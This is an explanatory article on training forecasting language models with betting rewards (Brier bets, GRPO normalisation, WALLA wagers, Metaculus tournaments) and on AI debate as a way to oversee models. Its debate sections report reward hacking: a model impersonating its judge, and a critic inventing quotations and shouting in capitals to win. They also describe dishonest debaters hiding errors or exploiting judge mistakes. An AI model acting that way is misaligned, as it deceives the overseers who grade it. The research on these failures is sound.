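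Using models from different developers helps, but the World Cup models came from four developers and still agreed. They had all searched the same web, and their probabilities for a win by the first-named team correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99. Even Gemini's forecasts were close to the market odds, though only 12 percent of them mentioned the odds. Giving two models different evidence would probably give them more to bet about.

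## What do models learn when they are trained by betting against each other?

When two forecasting models bet on real events and a developer uses their winnings as the training reward, what they learn depends on the betting rule. With a Brier bet, a model with a credence of 0.7 learns to report 0.70. If the models trade one contract at the midpoint of their reports, and credences are fixed and uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, the same model learns to report about 0.63. If the reward goes to whichever model's report is closer to the outcome, that model learns to report 1.

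In each case the developer uses reinforcement learning. After the event resolves, the training program adjusts the model's weights to make answers with above-average rewards more likely.

### A Brier bet as a reward

In a Brier bet, A's reward is B's Brier score minus A's own. B's score doesn't depend on A's report, so it shifts the reward for every report A might have made by the same amount. On average, A's weights therefore change as they would if A were trained only to minimize its own Brier score, whether B is accurate, biased or picking numbers at random.

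B's score can still make the training less noisy. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.8 and A reports exactly that. A's own penalty is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so luck can change its reward by 0.60. In a Brier bet against a B that reports 0.6, A gains 0.12 or loses 0.28, a difference of only 0.40. But if B reports 0.3, the difference is 1.00. B reduces the noise only if its report is closer to A's than 0.5 is, because the ordinary Brier score is equivalent, apart from a constant, to a Brier bet against an opponent that always reports 0.5.

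A good opponent for this purpose is the same model answering the same question again. A standard method, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), already works this way. It has the model answer each question several times and subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward. Kilgour and Gerchak's payment rule for human forecasters uses the same subtraction. When the rewards are Brier scores and the model answers each question twice, RLOO is a series of Brier bets between two copies of the model.

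Self-play is less powerful for forecasting than for a game such as Go, where copies of a model can play each other millions of times and the rules determine who won. A bet on a forecast needs a real event to settle it, so two copies that bet against each other learn only from the outcomes they are given.

### When the rewards cancel

If A and B are copies with the same weights, a mistake in the training program can keep them from learning anything from their bets. Suppose A reports 0.8, B reports 0.6 and the event happens. A's reward is 0.12 and B's is −0.12. The two rewards always sum to zero, so if the program credits the sum to both answers, the weights never change.

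The program should instead credit each reward only to the answer that earned it. In this example, if the true chance is 0.8, a report of 0.8 gains an average of 0.04 per bet and a report of 0.6 loses the same amount, so the model becomes more likely to report 0.8 and less likely to report 0.6. Another solution is to freeze an older copy of the model and train only its opponent. If the program directly calculates how the reward changes with the report, it has to treat the opponent's report as a constant.

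### A fixed stake at the midpoint

When the models trade one contract at the midpoint, A's best report depends on B's. Suppose two copies have a typical credence of 0.7, and private differences move each copy's credence up or down by as much as 0.15, with every amount equally likely. If neither would change its credence on learning the other's report, the equilibrium formula from Cramton and colleagues implies that each copy shifts its report a third of the way from its credence toward the opponent's median of 0.7. A copy with a credence of 0.82 therefore reports 0.78.

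Training on real outcomes can reverse this distortion if each copy has evidence that the other lacks. Suppose an event has a 0.5 chance of happening before anyone investigates. Each copy reads a different document, which raises or lowers the chance by up to 0.2, and the two effects add together. If A's document raises the chance by 0.15, A's credence is 0.65. With fixed beliefs, A would report 0.60, but in equilibrium, training on real outcomes leads it to report 0.70.

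This is because a slightly higher report turns A from a seller into a buyer only when B's report is almost the same as A's. In that case B's document was as favorable as A's and the true chance is 0.80, so A gains by buying at 0.70. An observer therefore can't tell whether to correct the copies' reports up or down without knowing how their evidence is related.

Copies with identical information have neither problem. If both have a credence of 0.7 and B reports 0.7, A expects to lose by reporting anything else. If A reports 0.72, it pays 0.71 for a bet it values at 0.7, and if it reports 0.68, it sells that bet for 0.69. If both copies start by reporting 0.6, either can gain by reporting 0.61 and buying at 0.605, so the reports climb to 0.7.

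### A reward for being closer

Suppose the model whose report is closer to the outcome receives 1 and the other receives 0. If A's credence is 0.7, its expected score is 0.7 with a report above B's and 0.3 with a report below B's. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so A can never do better than to report 1, whatever B reports. If B reports 1 for the same reason, they tie. Each model reports 1 if its credence is above 0.5 and 0 if it is below, so an observer learns only which outcome each model's credence favors.

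Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, studied forecasters who care about both their score and whether they beat a rival, and found that they should typically exaggerate toward 0 or 1. Suppose forecaster A receives a bonus of 1 for beating forecaster B, and A's Brier score is subtracted whether or not it wins. If B's report is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and A's credence is 0.7, A does best to report 0.90. With a bonus of 0.2, A does best to report 0.74.

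Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that exaggeration can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident, but someone who understands their incentives can correct for it. In the example with a bonus of 1, a report of 0.90 reveals a credence of 0.7. But every credence of 0.75 or more leads to a report of 1, so the exact credence can't be recovered from that report.

### Contests with one prize

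The same problem affects contests in which only the best forecaster wins a prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2017 Kaggle contest on college basketball. The winner built models of the games and of his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly best if the reports and outcomes fully determine the winner. The outcomes allow only finitely many patterns of winning and losing, but a forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must do equally well. For two forecasters, they solve this with the lottery described earlier, in which the forecasters make a Brier bet with their chances of winning a sponsor's prize. Under mild conditions, no other truthful contest between two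 forecasters on one event picks the more accurate one more often. A developer training models doesn't need the lottery, because a program can give each model a fraction of the reward.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best forecaster in a contest can do better by reporting probabilities far from her true beliefs, even when there are many events. Many people had assumed that enough events would make forecasters roughly honest. In the paper's example, one forecaster knows that each event has a 0.9 chance of going a particular way, while her rivals know nothing and report 0.5. With at least 32 events, she does better by reporting 0.7 throughout than by reporting 0.9.

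A forecaster who reports 0.9 beats a rival who reports 0.5 only if more than 70 percent of the events happen. If she reports 0.7 instead, the threshold falls to 60 percent. But the advantage of reporting 0.7 is tiny, because with 32 events an honest forecaster who reports 0.9 would lose to this rival in only about one contest in 1,200. A model would probably need an enormous number of contests to learn to hedge this way.

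Monroe and colleagues also prove that two forecasters will be approximately truthful if both have a chance of winning and are uncertain enough about each other and about the events. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) shows that forecasters also stay approximately truthful when a standard online learning algorithm chooses the winner. The number of events needed to find a nearly best forecaster then grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters.

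### Ranking a model's own forecasts

Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, trained two models, each with 14 billion parameters, by rewarding the forecast closer to the outcome. Each model made two different forecasts for each of 9,427 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and the researchers ranked the closer forecast above the other. They then trained the models on these rankings using direct preference optimization, which makes higher-ranked answers more likely relative to lower-ranked ones while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point.

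The training ignores how large an error is, because squaring the errors doesn't change which forecast is closer to the outcome. This undercuts the suggestion by Turtel and colleagues that the squared error in the Brier score naturally limits overconfidence. Suppose an event has a chance of 0.7 and the model is at first equally likely to answer 0.7 or 0.9. The answer of 0.9 wins 70 percent of the comparisons. At the researchers' settings, a model that fitted such comparisons perfectly would become (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800, times as likely to answer 0.9 as 0.7.

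The training nevertheless improved the forecasts. On 2,300 later questions, the average Brier score of one model, Phi-4, fell from 0.221 to 0.200. A control version trained on random rankings scored 0.214. The share of Phi-4's forecasts within about 22 percentage points of the outcome (a Brier score below 0.05) rose from 21 to 35.7 percent. The share more than about 71 points off (a score above 0.5) also rose, from 7.3 to 8.9 percent.

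We would expect this if a cautious model became bolder, although better reasoning could also explain most of it. The researchers gave the model only one pair of forecasts per question and found that accuracy stopped improving after four or five passes through the data. That much training may have corrected the model's excess caution without pushing its forecasts all the way to 0 or 1.

Turtel and other colleagues later used the negative Brier score itself as the reward, in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). But *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), citing that paper, warns that forecasts may still approach 0 or 100 percent after enough training, and suggests stopping early. One possible cause is repetition, since a model that has memorized an outcome scores best by forecasting 0 or 100 percent. Another is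 a common training step that changes the reward.

### How normalization brings back the problem

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). As in RLOO, the model answers a question several times and the program compares the rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary.

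With two answers per question, dividing by the standard deviation turns a Brier bet into a reward for being closer to the outcome by any margin. If the Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.16, subtracting the average gives rewards of 0.06 and −0.06. Dividing these by their standard deviation of 0.06 gives final rewards of 1 and −1. Scores of 0.04 and 0.05 would give the same final rewards.

Larger groups have a similar problem. Suppose a model's answers cluster around 0.7, which is the true chance. Raising a report by 0.01 improves its Brier score by about 0.006 if the event happens and worsens it by about 0.014 if it doesn't. Since the event has a 70% chance of happening, these effects cancel out on average. But rewards vary more widely when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalty relative to the gain and makes a higher report look better than it is.

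The training then acts as if the odds were (7/3)², or a probability of 0.84. Once the answers cluster there, the target moves to 0.93, and then keeps moving toward 1. The logarithmic score gives the same sequence of targets.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) demonstrated the effect with logarithmic scores in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They first trained a minimal model on 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, where each category had its own probability of a yes. With standard GRPO, the model learned to report 0.99 whenever the true probability was above 0.5 and 0.01 whenever it was below. Without the division, its reports were accurate. They then trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the results of gene-editing experiments.

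| | Average calibration error | Accuracy of yes-or-no predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated questions, GRPO | 0.239 | 75% |
| Simulated questions, GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% |
| Gene-editing experiments, GRPO | 0.292 | 67% |
| Gene-editing experiments, GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 68% |

A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem, because rounding a probability of 0.7 up to 1 doesn't change the yes-or-no answer.

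*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to questions with several possible answers, where the division can make forecasts too extreme or too moderate, or shift probability from one answer to another. When the researchers trained the model GLM-4.5-Air on real events, its forecasts became too extreme. The division worsened both Brier and logarithmic scores, whichever of the two was the reward, and hardly affected accuracy.

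A developer who wants two models to learn from a Brier bet should therefore not normalize the winnings, though dividing them by a constant is harmless because the constant is the same whether or not the event happens.

### Recent training on real outcomes

Ye and colleagues (October 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air to search for news and forecast the same event on several dates before it resolved. They used 1,028 events from Polymarket and removed the division from GRPO. On a later set of questions, the model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on a scale from 0 to 2, close to the 0.624 of a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the crowd's forecasts still had better logarithmic scores than the model's.

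When the original and trained models were given the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was better by about 0.06. Giving the same model articles found by the trained model instead of the original improved its score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the measured gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately rather than from finding better evidence.

In *Do Your Own Research*, also published in October, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with a Brier reward to train a smaller model that does its own searches. They report that calibration improved by 30 to 40 percent. The model scored 0.254 on 265 questions, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5 percent of the cost. A gap of 0.002 on so few questions is too small to show which model is better. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, always answering 50 percent would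 have scored 0.250, slightly better than either model.

*FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that trains agents on live questions. The researchers trained agents for eight consecutive days, then tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally improved from day to day.

Questions without a list of possible answers need a different score, because the model has to choose an answer as well as state its confidence p. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), the score is −(1 − p)² for a right answer and −1 − p² for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance c of being right, its expected score is

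−(p − c)² − 1 + c².

The model therefore does best by choosing the most likely answer and stating its true confidence. Without the extra penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, it could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

A program that rewards each answer for beating the group's average score is running a wager between copies of one model given the same question, though none of these projects was meant to make models bet.

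### Tournaments between bots

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which forecasting bots compete for money. On each question, its peer score compares a forecaster's logarithmic score with those of all the others. This is a form of Kilgour and Gerchak's rule, so a bot that maximizes only its expected peer score should report its true credences. The way Metaculus divides the prize money complicates this incentive.

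Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, criticized Metaculus tournaments for paying only the top few places, which encouraged forecasters to distort their probabilities and withhold information. Metaculus later began dividing the prize pool in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total peer score, with nothing for forecasters whose total is negative.

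Metaculus' *Introducing Simpler Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example with 30 questions and a $1,000 prize pool. One forecaster always scores 40, a second is just as good but joins halfway through, a third always scores 10, and two others have negative scores. The first three have totals of 1,200, 600 and 300, so they receive $762, $190 and $48.

Squaring the total encourages bots to take risks, because a lucky result adds more to the prize than an equally unlucky one takes away. Suppose A has a credence of 0.8, the other bots all report 0.6, and each squared point is worth a fixed amount of money. A's best report is 0.803 if it expects a total of 5,000 from its other questions, 0.817 if it expects 1,000, and 0.886 if it expects only 300. The distortion is therefore small for the leaders and grows as the expected total falls.

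In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 questions. According to Metaculus, the winner scored 5,442 in total and the bot in tenth place scored 3,750, so the best bots had little reason to exaggerate. A team of the best bots scored 1.25 points per question below a team of professional human forecasters, a gap small enough to be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20.03 points per question.

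Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* also allows only one prize-eligible bot per user. This makes it harder for a developer to enter several bots that take opposite risks and collect the prize for whichever does best.

### Letting models choose their stakes

In a Brier bet with a fixed scale, a model can't show how much better than its opponent it expects to be. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, published a rule in July 2026 that lets it do so. Under this rule, called WALLA, each model reports a probability and a wager w, and receives

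w × (its score − benchmark − c × w).

The score can be 1 minus the Brier score. The benchmark depends only on the other models' reports and wagers. When there are two models, it is the other model's score. The organizer chooses the constant c, then averages the reports, giving more weight to models with larger wagers.

In WALLA, a model's report affects only its own score, so it does best to report its credence, whatever it wagers. This holds even if seeing the other models' reports would change its credence. In Lambert and colleagues' mechanism, a model can gain by misreporting if the others wager more when the event is going to happen. WALLA avoids this because only the model's own wager multiplies its score.

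The last term, c × w, stops a confident model from wagering as much as it can. If a model's credence implies an expected advantage of d over the benchmark, its expected payoff is wd − cw², which is highest when w = d/(2c). Luo and colleagues set c to ½ in their experiments, so the best wager equals the expected advantage. With fixed credences of 0.8 and 0.6, A and B each have an expected advantage of 0.04 and wager 0.04. A model with a negative expected advantage wagers nothing and has no influence on the combined forecast.

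The payouts don't sum to zero. If A and B both wager 0.04, the organizer keeps 0.0016 whatever happens. But if A wagers much more than B and wins, B's loss doesn't cover A's gain and the organizer has to pay the difference. With scores between 0 and 1, this deficit can't exceed 1/(4c) per question, or 0.5 in the experiments, however many models take part. A larger c lowers the limit but also shrinks the wagers. The deficit doesn't matter if the payouts are only training rewards, because nobody has to fund them.

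With more than two models, the organizer has to choose between two benchmarks for each model's score. One is the average of the other models' scores, weighted by their wagers, which allows a model whose report lies between the others' to make a sure profit. The other is the score of their average report, which prevents that sure profit. But it can let a model gain when a rival's forecast improves, because the improvement may make the average report worse.

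### How WALLA performed

Luo and colleagues tested the rule on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, two of them specialized in medicine. They left the models' forecasts unchanged and trained a small network for each model to set the wager based on the model's internal activity. The experiments therefore test whether wagers can identify the better forecaster, but not whether the payouts make models honest.

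The table shows the accuracy of the combined forecasts on the first benchmark. The central method in the last column has access to every model's internal activity.

| Test | Equal weights | WALLA | Central method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, four copies of one model, one with a relevant abstract | 71.7% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| PubMedQA, four different models, one with a relevant abstract | 76.5% | 82.1% | 84.8% |
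| The same, with an irrelevant abstract for another model | 74.6% | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| MedMCQA, four different models | 76.5% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| MMLU, four different models | 85.2% | 86.8% | 87.1% |
| ARC-Challenge, four different models | 87.4% | 89.9% | 90.4% |

WALLA helped most when one copy had information that the others lacked. On MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, it also beat the best single model, which scored 79.8 percent. On the more general MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the best single model did slightly better than WALLA, scoring 87.2 and 90.4 percent.

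The researchers also built a set of artificial forecasting problems, BayesX, in which evidence often makes a well-informed model less certain. When one of four copies had the evidence, the combined forecast diverged from the correct probabilities by 0.022 under WALLA and by 0.256 with equal weights. Giving more weight to more confident copies raised the divergence to 0.614, because the copies without evidence were often the most confident. With twelve copies, the divergence was 0.126 under WALLA and 0.487 with equal weights.

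All four models lost money on average from their wagers on MMLU, and two of the four did on MedMCQA, although any of them could have broken even by wagering nothing. Recalibrating one model's probabilities roughly halved its losses on MedMCQA.

The training method probably explains part of the losses. Each network learned to predict the wager that would have been best in hindsight, which is zero whenever the model does worse than the benchmark. Suppose A reports 0.8, B reports 0.6 and the true chance is 0.8. A beats B by 0.12 if the event happens and trails B by 0.28 if it doesn't, so the best wagers in hindsight are 0.12 and 0. A network trained on these numbers learns to wager their probability-weighted average, 0.096. But A's expected advantage is only 0.04, and a wager of 0.096 loses money on average. Training the networks directly on the payouts would avoid this bias.

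## What do stakes add to a debate between models?

In the wagers so far, models state a probability and wait for the outcome, but in a debate they also argue their case to a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two models each give an answer, then take turns making short statements. A human decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and the winner gains reward that the loser loses.

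One of their examples is a debate about where to go on vacation. One model suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to assess whether the passport can arrive in time, instead of comparing everything about the two places.

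Debate depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Irving and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. A simple judge program identified the digit from six random pixels 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest debater and a dishonest one took turns choosing the pixels, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9 percent of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) later applied the method to questions about short stories that only the debaters could read in full.

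Irving and colleagues also suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that a weak point is open to attack only if the debater has overstated it. Otherwise, when an argument combines several weak pieces of evidence, an opponent can always attack one of them. A Brier bet between the debaters would give them a direct reason to state these probabilities honestly, but something has to settle the bet.

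### When the verdict settles the bet

A bet elicits a credence about whatever settles it. The judge's verdict is the most convenient way to settle the bet, because every debate produces one. Suppose, though, that a debater gives its claim a probability of 0.6 but expects the judge to agree with probability 0.75, perhaps because the claim sounds plausible. If the verdict settles a Brier bet with a scale of $10, the debater does best to report 0.75, since reporting 0.6 would lower its expected payoff by 22.5 cents. The report of 0.75 is an honest forecast of the verdict, but it overstates how likely the debater thinks the claim is to be true.

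An observer who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this. If the judge accepts 95 percent of true claims and 45 percent of false ones, a debater with a credence of 0.6 in a claim expects the judge to accept it with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.75, and the observer can work back from 0.75 to 0.6. But training changes the error rates, because debaters learn which mistakes the judge makes.

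Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where they trained a model to solve mathematics problems and used a weaker model as the judge. When the model worked alone, the judge accepted more and more of its answers, even after they had started getting worse. The model had learned to impersonate the judge in its own text, and did so in about 90 percent of answers by 30 percent of the way through training.

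Adding a critic, played by the same model, kept the verdicts accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The researchers had to limit the length of the critic's objections because the critic otherwise won almost every debate by being long-winded. When they weakened the judge, the critic routinely made up quotations from its opponent and used capital letters for emphasis, and the judge often accepted its claims.

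Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic with the correct answers available. It learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when they rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Such a critic could be almost sure that a solution is wrong and still have good reason to bet that the judge will accept the solution.

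Forecasts of the verdict can still save the judge time. If both debaters are almost certain that the judge will accept a claim, the judge can skip most debates about such claims and hear a random few of them to settle the bets.

### Other ways to settle the bet

If a debate is about next month's inflation figure, official statistics can settle the bet, so a debater with a credence of 0.6 should report 0.6, however it expects the judge to rule. But debate is most useful for questions that nobody can easily check. Some of these, such as whether a large program is free of serious flaws, may never have a clear answer.

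An organizer could instead investigate a random sample of claims thoroughly and cancel the bets on the rest. If it audits one claim in 20 and makes the bets 20 times larger, the debaters' expected gains and losses are the same as if it audited every claim. But training would need roughly 20 times as many debates, because most would produce no reward from the bet.

The organizer must choose which claims to audit without regard to whether they look true. Suppose the organizer favors suspicious claims, and audits 10 percent of the true ones and 20 percent of the false ones. A debater's report matters only if the claim is audited, so the debater should report how likely the claim is to be true given an audit. If its credence is 0.6, that is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.08), or about 0.43. Audits also can't settle claims that even an expert with plenty of time couldn't check. A model that recognizes such claims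 might learn to be honest only about claims that can be checked.

A stronger judge brings the verdict closer to the truth. If the judge errs at random on 5 percent of claims, a debater with a credence of 0.6 should report 0.59. Systematic mistakes are a bigger problem, because a debater that knows the judge holds a common misconception should bet on it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes theoretical work showing that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and tests panels of judges as a remedy.

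Human judges may remain far from reliable even when debate helps them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's average Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate; always answering 50 percent would have scored 0.25. When people heard from only one AI adviser, their average score worsened from 0.266 to 0.335.

### A visible stake is also an argument

A judge may find a claim more credible if a debater has bet heavily on it. A debater trying to win the debate then has a reason to overstate its credence, even if the bet will eventually be settled by whether the claim is true.

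The debater faces the same trade-off as the expert with an interest in flood barriers. Let V be the value of winning the debate and d the scale of the Brier bet. Suppose that raising the report by m raises the chance of winning by J × m. A debater that overstates its credence by m expects to gain VJm from the judge and lose dm² on the bet, so its best overstatement is

m = VJ/(2d).

If V and d are both 1 and J is 0.2, the debater overstates its credence by 0.1 and reports 0.7 instead of 0.6.

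A judge that knows debaters overstate their credences by 0.1 could subtract 0.1 from every report, but the debaters would still have to exaggerate, because the judge would take an honest report of 0.6 to mean a credence of 0.5. Debaters with credences of 0.9 or more would all report 1, so the judge couldn't tell them apart.

AI judges probably respond to displays of confidence. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that several reward models, which score other models' answers during training, gave higher scores to direct answers whether or not they were correct. The capital letters in Kenton and colleagues' experiment may have worked for a similar reason.

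Hiding the stakes from the judge makes J zero, so honesty is optimal again. A debater could still boast about its bet in a speech, but the judge should ignore the boast because the debater could claim any number. Hiding the stakes also deprives the judge of information. Luo and colleagues found that models learned to wager almost nothing when they lacked the relevant document, and a judge would want to know when that happens.

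Reliable confidence scores can improve a debate. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025), models saw each other's scores while debating. When GPT-4o mini debated Phi on MMLU questions, the final answers were right 83.5 percent of the time with calibrated scores and 80.1 percent with uncalibrated ones. Without calibration, the debater with the right answer often had the lower score.

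The organizer could also drop the prize for winning, which makes V zero. This removes the reason to exaggerate only if something other than the verdict settles the bet. If the verdict settles it, a visible stake influences the verdict it is supposed to forecast, so the debater can still gain by misreporting.

Without a prize, the debaters also have little reason to argue well. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes training that rewarded models for correct answers and for their stated confidence. The models stopped engaging with each other's reasoning and gave only a final answer until the researchers changed the training to encourage engagement.

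It therefore seems better to keep the prize, hide the stakes from the judge and settle the bets by random audits. A debater could then argue as hard as it can for a claim while privately reporting a probability of only 0.6.

### How confident debaters are

No published experiment seems to have trained debaters on a Brier bet, but several have measured debaters' confidence. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran three-round debates on six policy questions between ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After each speech, the models stated their chance of winning as a bet from 0 to 100, which the prompt told them to think of as a dollar amount.

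There were 60 debates in each of four conditions. The table shows the average stated chance of winning.

| Condition | After the opening speeches | After the closing speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, private bets | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Copies of one model, private bets | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies told that their chance was exactly 50%, private bets | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Copies of one model, bets visible to both | 63.5% | 74.2% |

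Since only one side can win, the models' average estimates of their chances of winning should all have been 50 percent. Instead, the models became more confident after reading their opponents' arguments. In 61.7 percent of the debates between different models, both sides ended up putting their chances above 75 percent.

Making the bets visible had almost no effect on their size. This is weak evidence about whether models exaggerate to impress a judge, because the AI jury judged only the debates between different models. When a model's private notes included a numerical estimate of its chances, its bet didn't match the notes 20.4 percent of the time with visible bets and 17.6 percent of the time when copies of a model bet privately.

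These bets were on who would win the debate, so even a well-calibrated debater would have had to predict the jury. That would have been hard, because the judges often disagreed and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The side opposing the motion won about 70 percent of the time, so a debater that knew this should have started with about 70 percent confidence of winning when opposing a motion and 30 percent when defending one.

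A Brier bet would penalize this overconfidence. If two evenly matched debaters both claimed an 83 percent chance of winning, each would expect to gain more than $4 at a scale of $10, but on average they would gain nothing. Against an opponent that said 50 percent, either would lose an average of $1.09 per bet. Training on these losses should reduce the overconfidence, but just changing the prompt also helped. When Prasad and Nguyen asked models to consider why their opponent might win, their confidence rose by only 3 points during the debate. Today's models are much stronger than those in the study and may be better calibrated.

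Debate doesn't necessarily make models' confidence about facts more accurate either. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), the models' confidence after a second round correlated at 0.69 with their confidence after the first, but at only 0.10 with whether they were right. Answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.9 were right about 58 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for those between 0.6 and 0.7.

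### Betting on each step of an argument

A bet on the main claim doesn't help the judge find a mistake in a long argument. In some versions of debate, one model breaks its claim into subclaims and its opponent chooses one to dispute. A dishonest model can exploit this format by hiding the mistake where neither model can find it.

For example, suppose a model claims that a very large number is prime. Both models can run a quick test that shows it isn't, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest model divides the possible values of the smallest factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that the factor isn't in it. One of these ten subclaims must be false, but the opponent can't identify which one to dispute.

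Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let the opponent express its uncertainty instead. One model, the prover, makes the claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them. The debate has five steps:

1. The prover says whether the main claim is true, and the estimator states a probability that it is. The prover gets a small reward, which is larger on average if the estimator leans the same way.
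2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims. The estimator states a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A program picks a combination at random according to these probabilities and works out whether it would make the claim true. The result settles a bet at the probability the estimator gave the claim earlier.
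5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and the models repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim and so settles the final bet.

In effect, the estimator sets a price for a contract and the prover decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. If the estimator gave a claim a probability of 0.5 but its answers about the subclaims imply 0.8, a prover that said 0.5 was too low expects to gain 0.3 per contract, and the estimator loses the same amount. The number of contracts grows each round, so an estimator that lies early can lose more later than it gained.

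In the example with the large number, the estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0. Its other probabilities put the smallest factor in exactly one of the ten ranges, with each range equally likely. Each subclaim has a probability of 0.9, but together they imply that the number isn't prime, so the prover gains nothing. If the prover picks a range and bets that 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. The estimator has to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims because ten independent subclaims at 0.9 would imply a 35 percent chance that the number is prime, and the prover could profit from the inconsistency.

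### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can secure a positive average payoff whatever the estimator does. They also prove that if a prover answers only 70 percent of questions correctly, some estimator can limit it to about 70 percent of that payoff, plus a small error. So if the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as it can, the prover does best by answering almost every question correctly.

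The honest prover's guarantee requires that the prover know the right answer to every subclaim that could come up and that its argument be stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims cause only small errors about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some fixed number ρ.

For example, if two-thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. A proof that needs all ten of its steps has a ρ of 10. Over n rounds, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/ρⁿ, on a scale where the last bet's maximum payoff is 1. With four rounds, the guaranteed payoff is 1/256 for the drug claim and 1/10,000 for the proof, so training on fragile arguments could take a very large number of debates.

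If an argument is unstable, an honest prover may fail to get a true claim accepted, but the limit on dishonest provers still holds. The 2025 version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem. A July 2026 version fixes it by changing the definition of stability.

The estimator may need much more computation than the prover if there are many subclaims. In the proof, the estimator's computation grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

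The theorem also assumes that the human's judgment in the last round is right. The earlier bets depend only on the estimator's own later probabilities, so only that final judgment connects the debate to the facts. If the human is systematically wrong about the final subclaims, the models have an incentive to predict those errors. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer could argue that a system trained by debate is safe, similarly assumes that human feedback reliably rewards correct answers.

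### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters as the estimator and the prover, using questions about long passages. Stronger models stood in for the human judge. Guan and Hou trained the estimator on its Brier score for subclaims the judge had labeled, and the prover with GRPO on rewards for finding the estimator's errors and reaching correct answers.

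Neither role learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and its Brier scores did not improve steadily. The prover's behavior hardly changed, and its average reward stayed negative or close to zero. The larger models did no better, although training the largest for 120 rounds of updates took four days.

Guan and Hou say their results don't refute the theory. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models learn in training, rather than to model size, but their experiment can't separate the two explanations. The provers often produced subclaims that had little to do with the main claim, and in a sample debate the estimator assigned probabilities near 50 percent to almost everything, even though it had access to the passage. Guan and Hou recommend checking that a prover can produce relevant subclaims, and training the estimator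 until it is well calibrated, before the two models compete.
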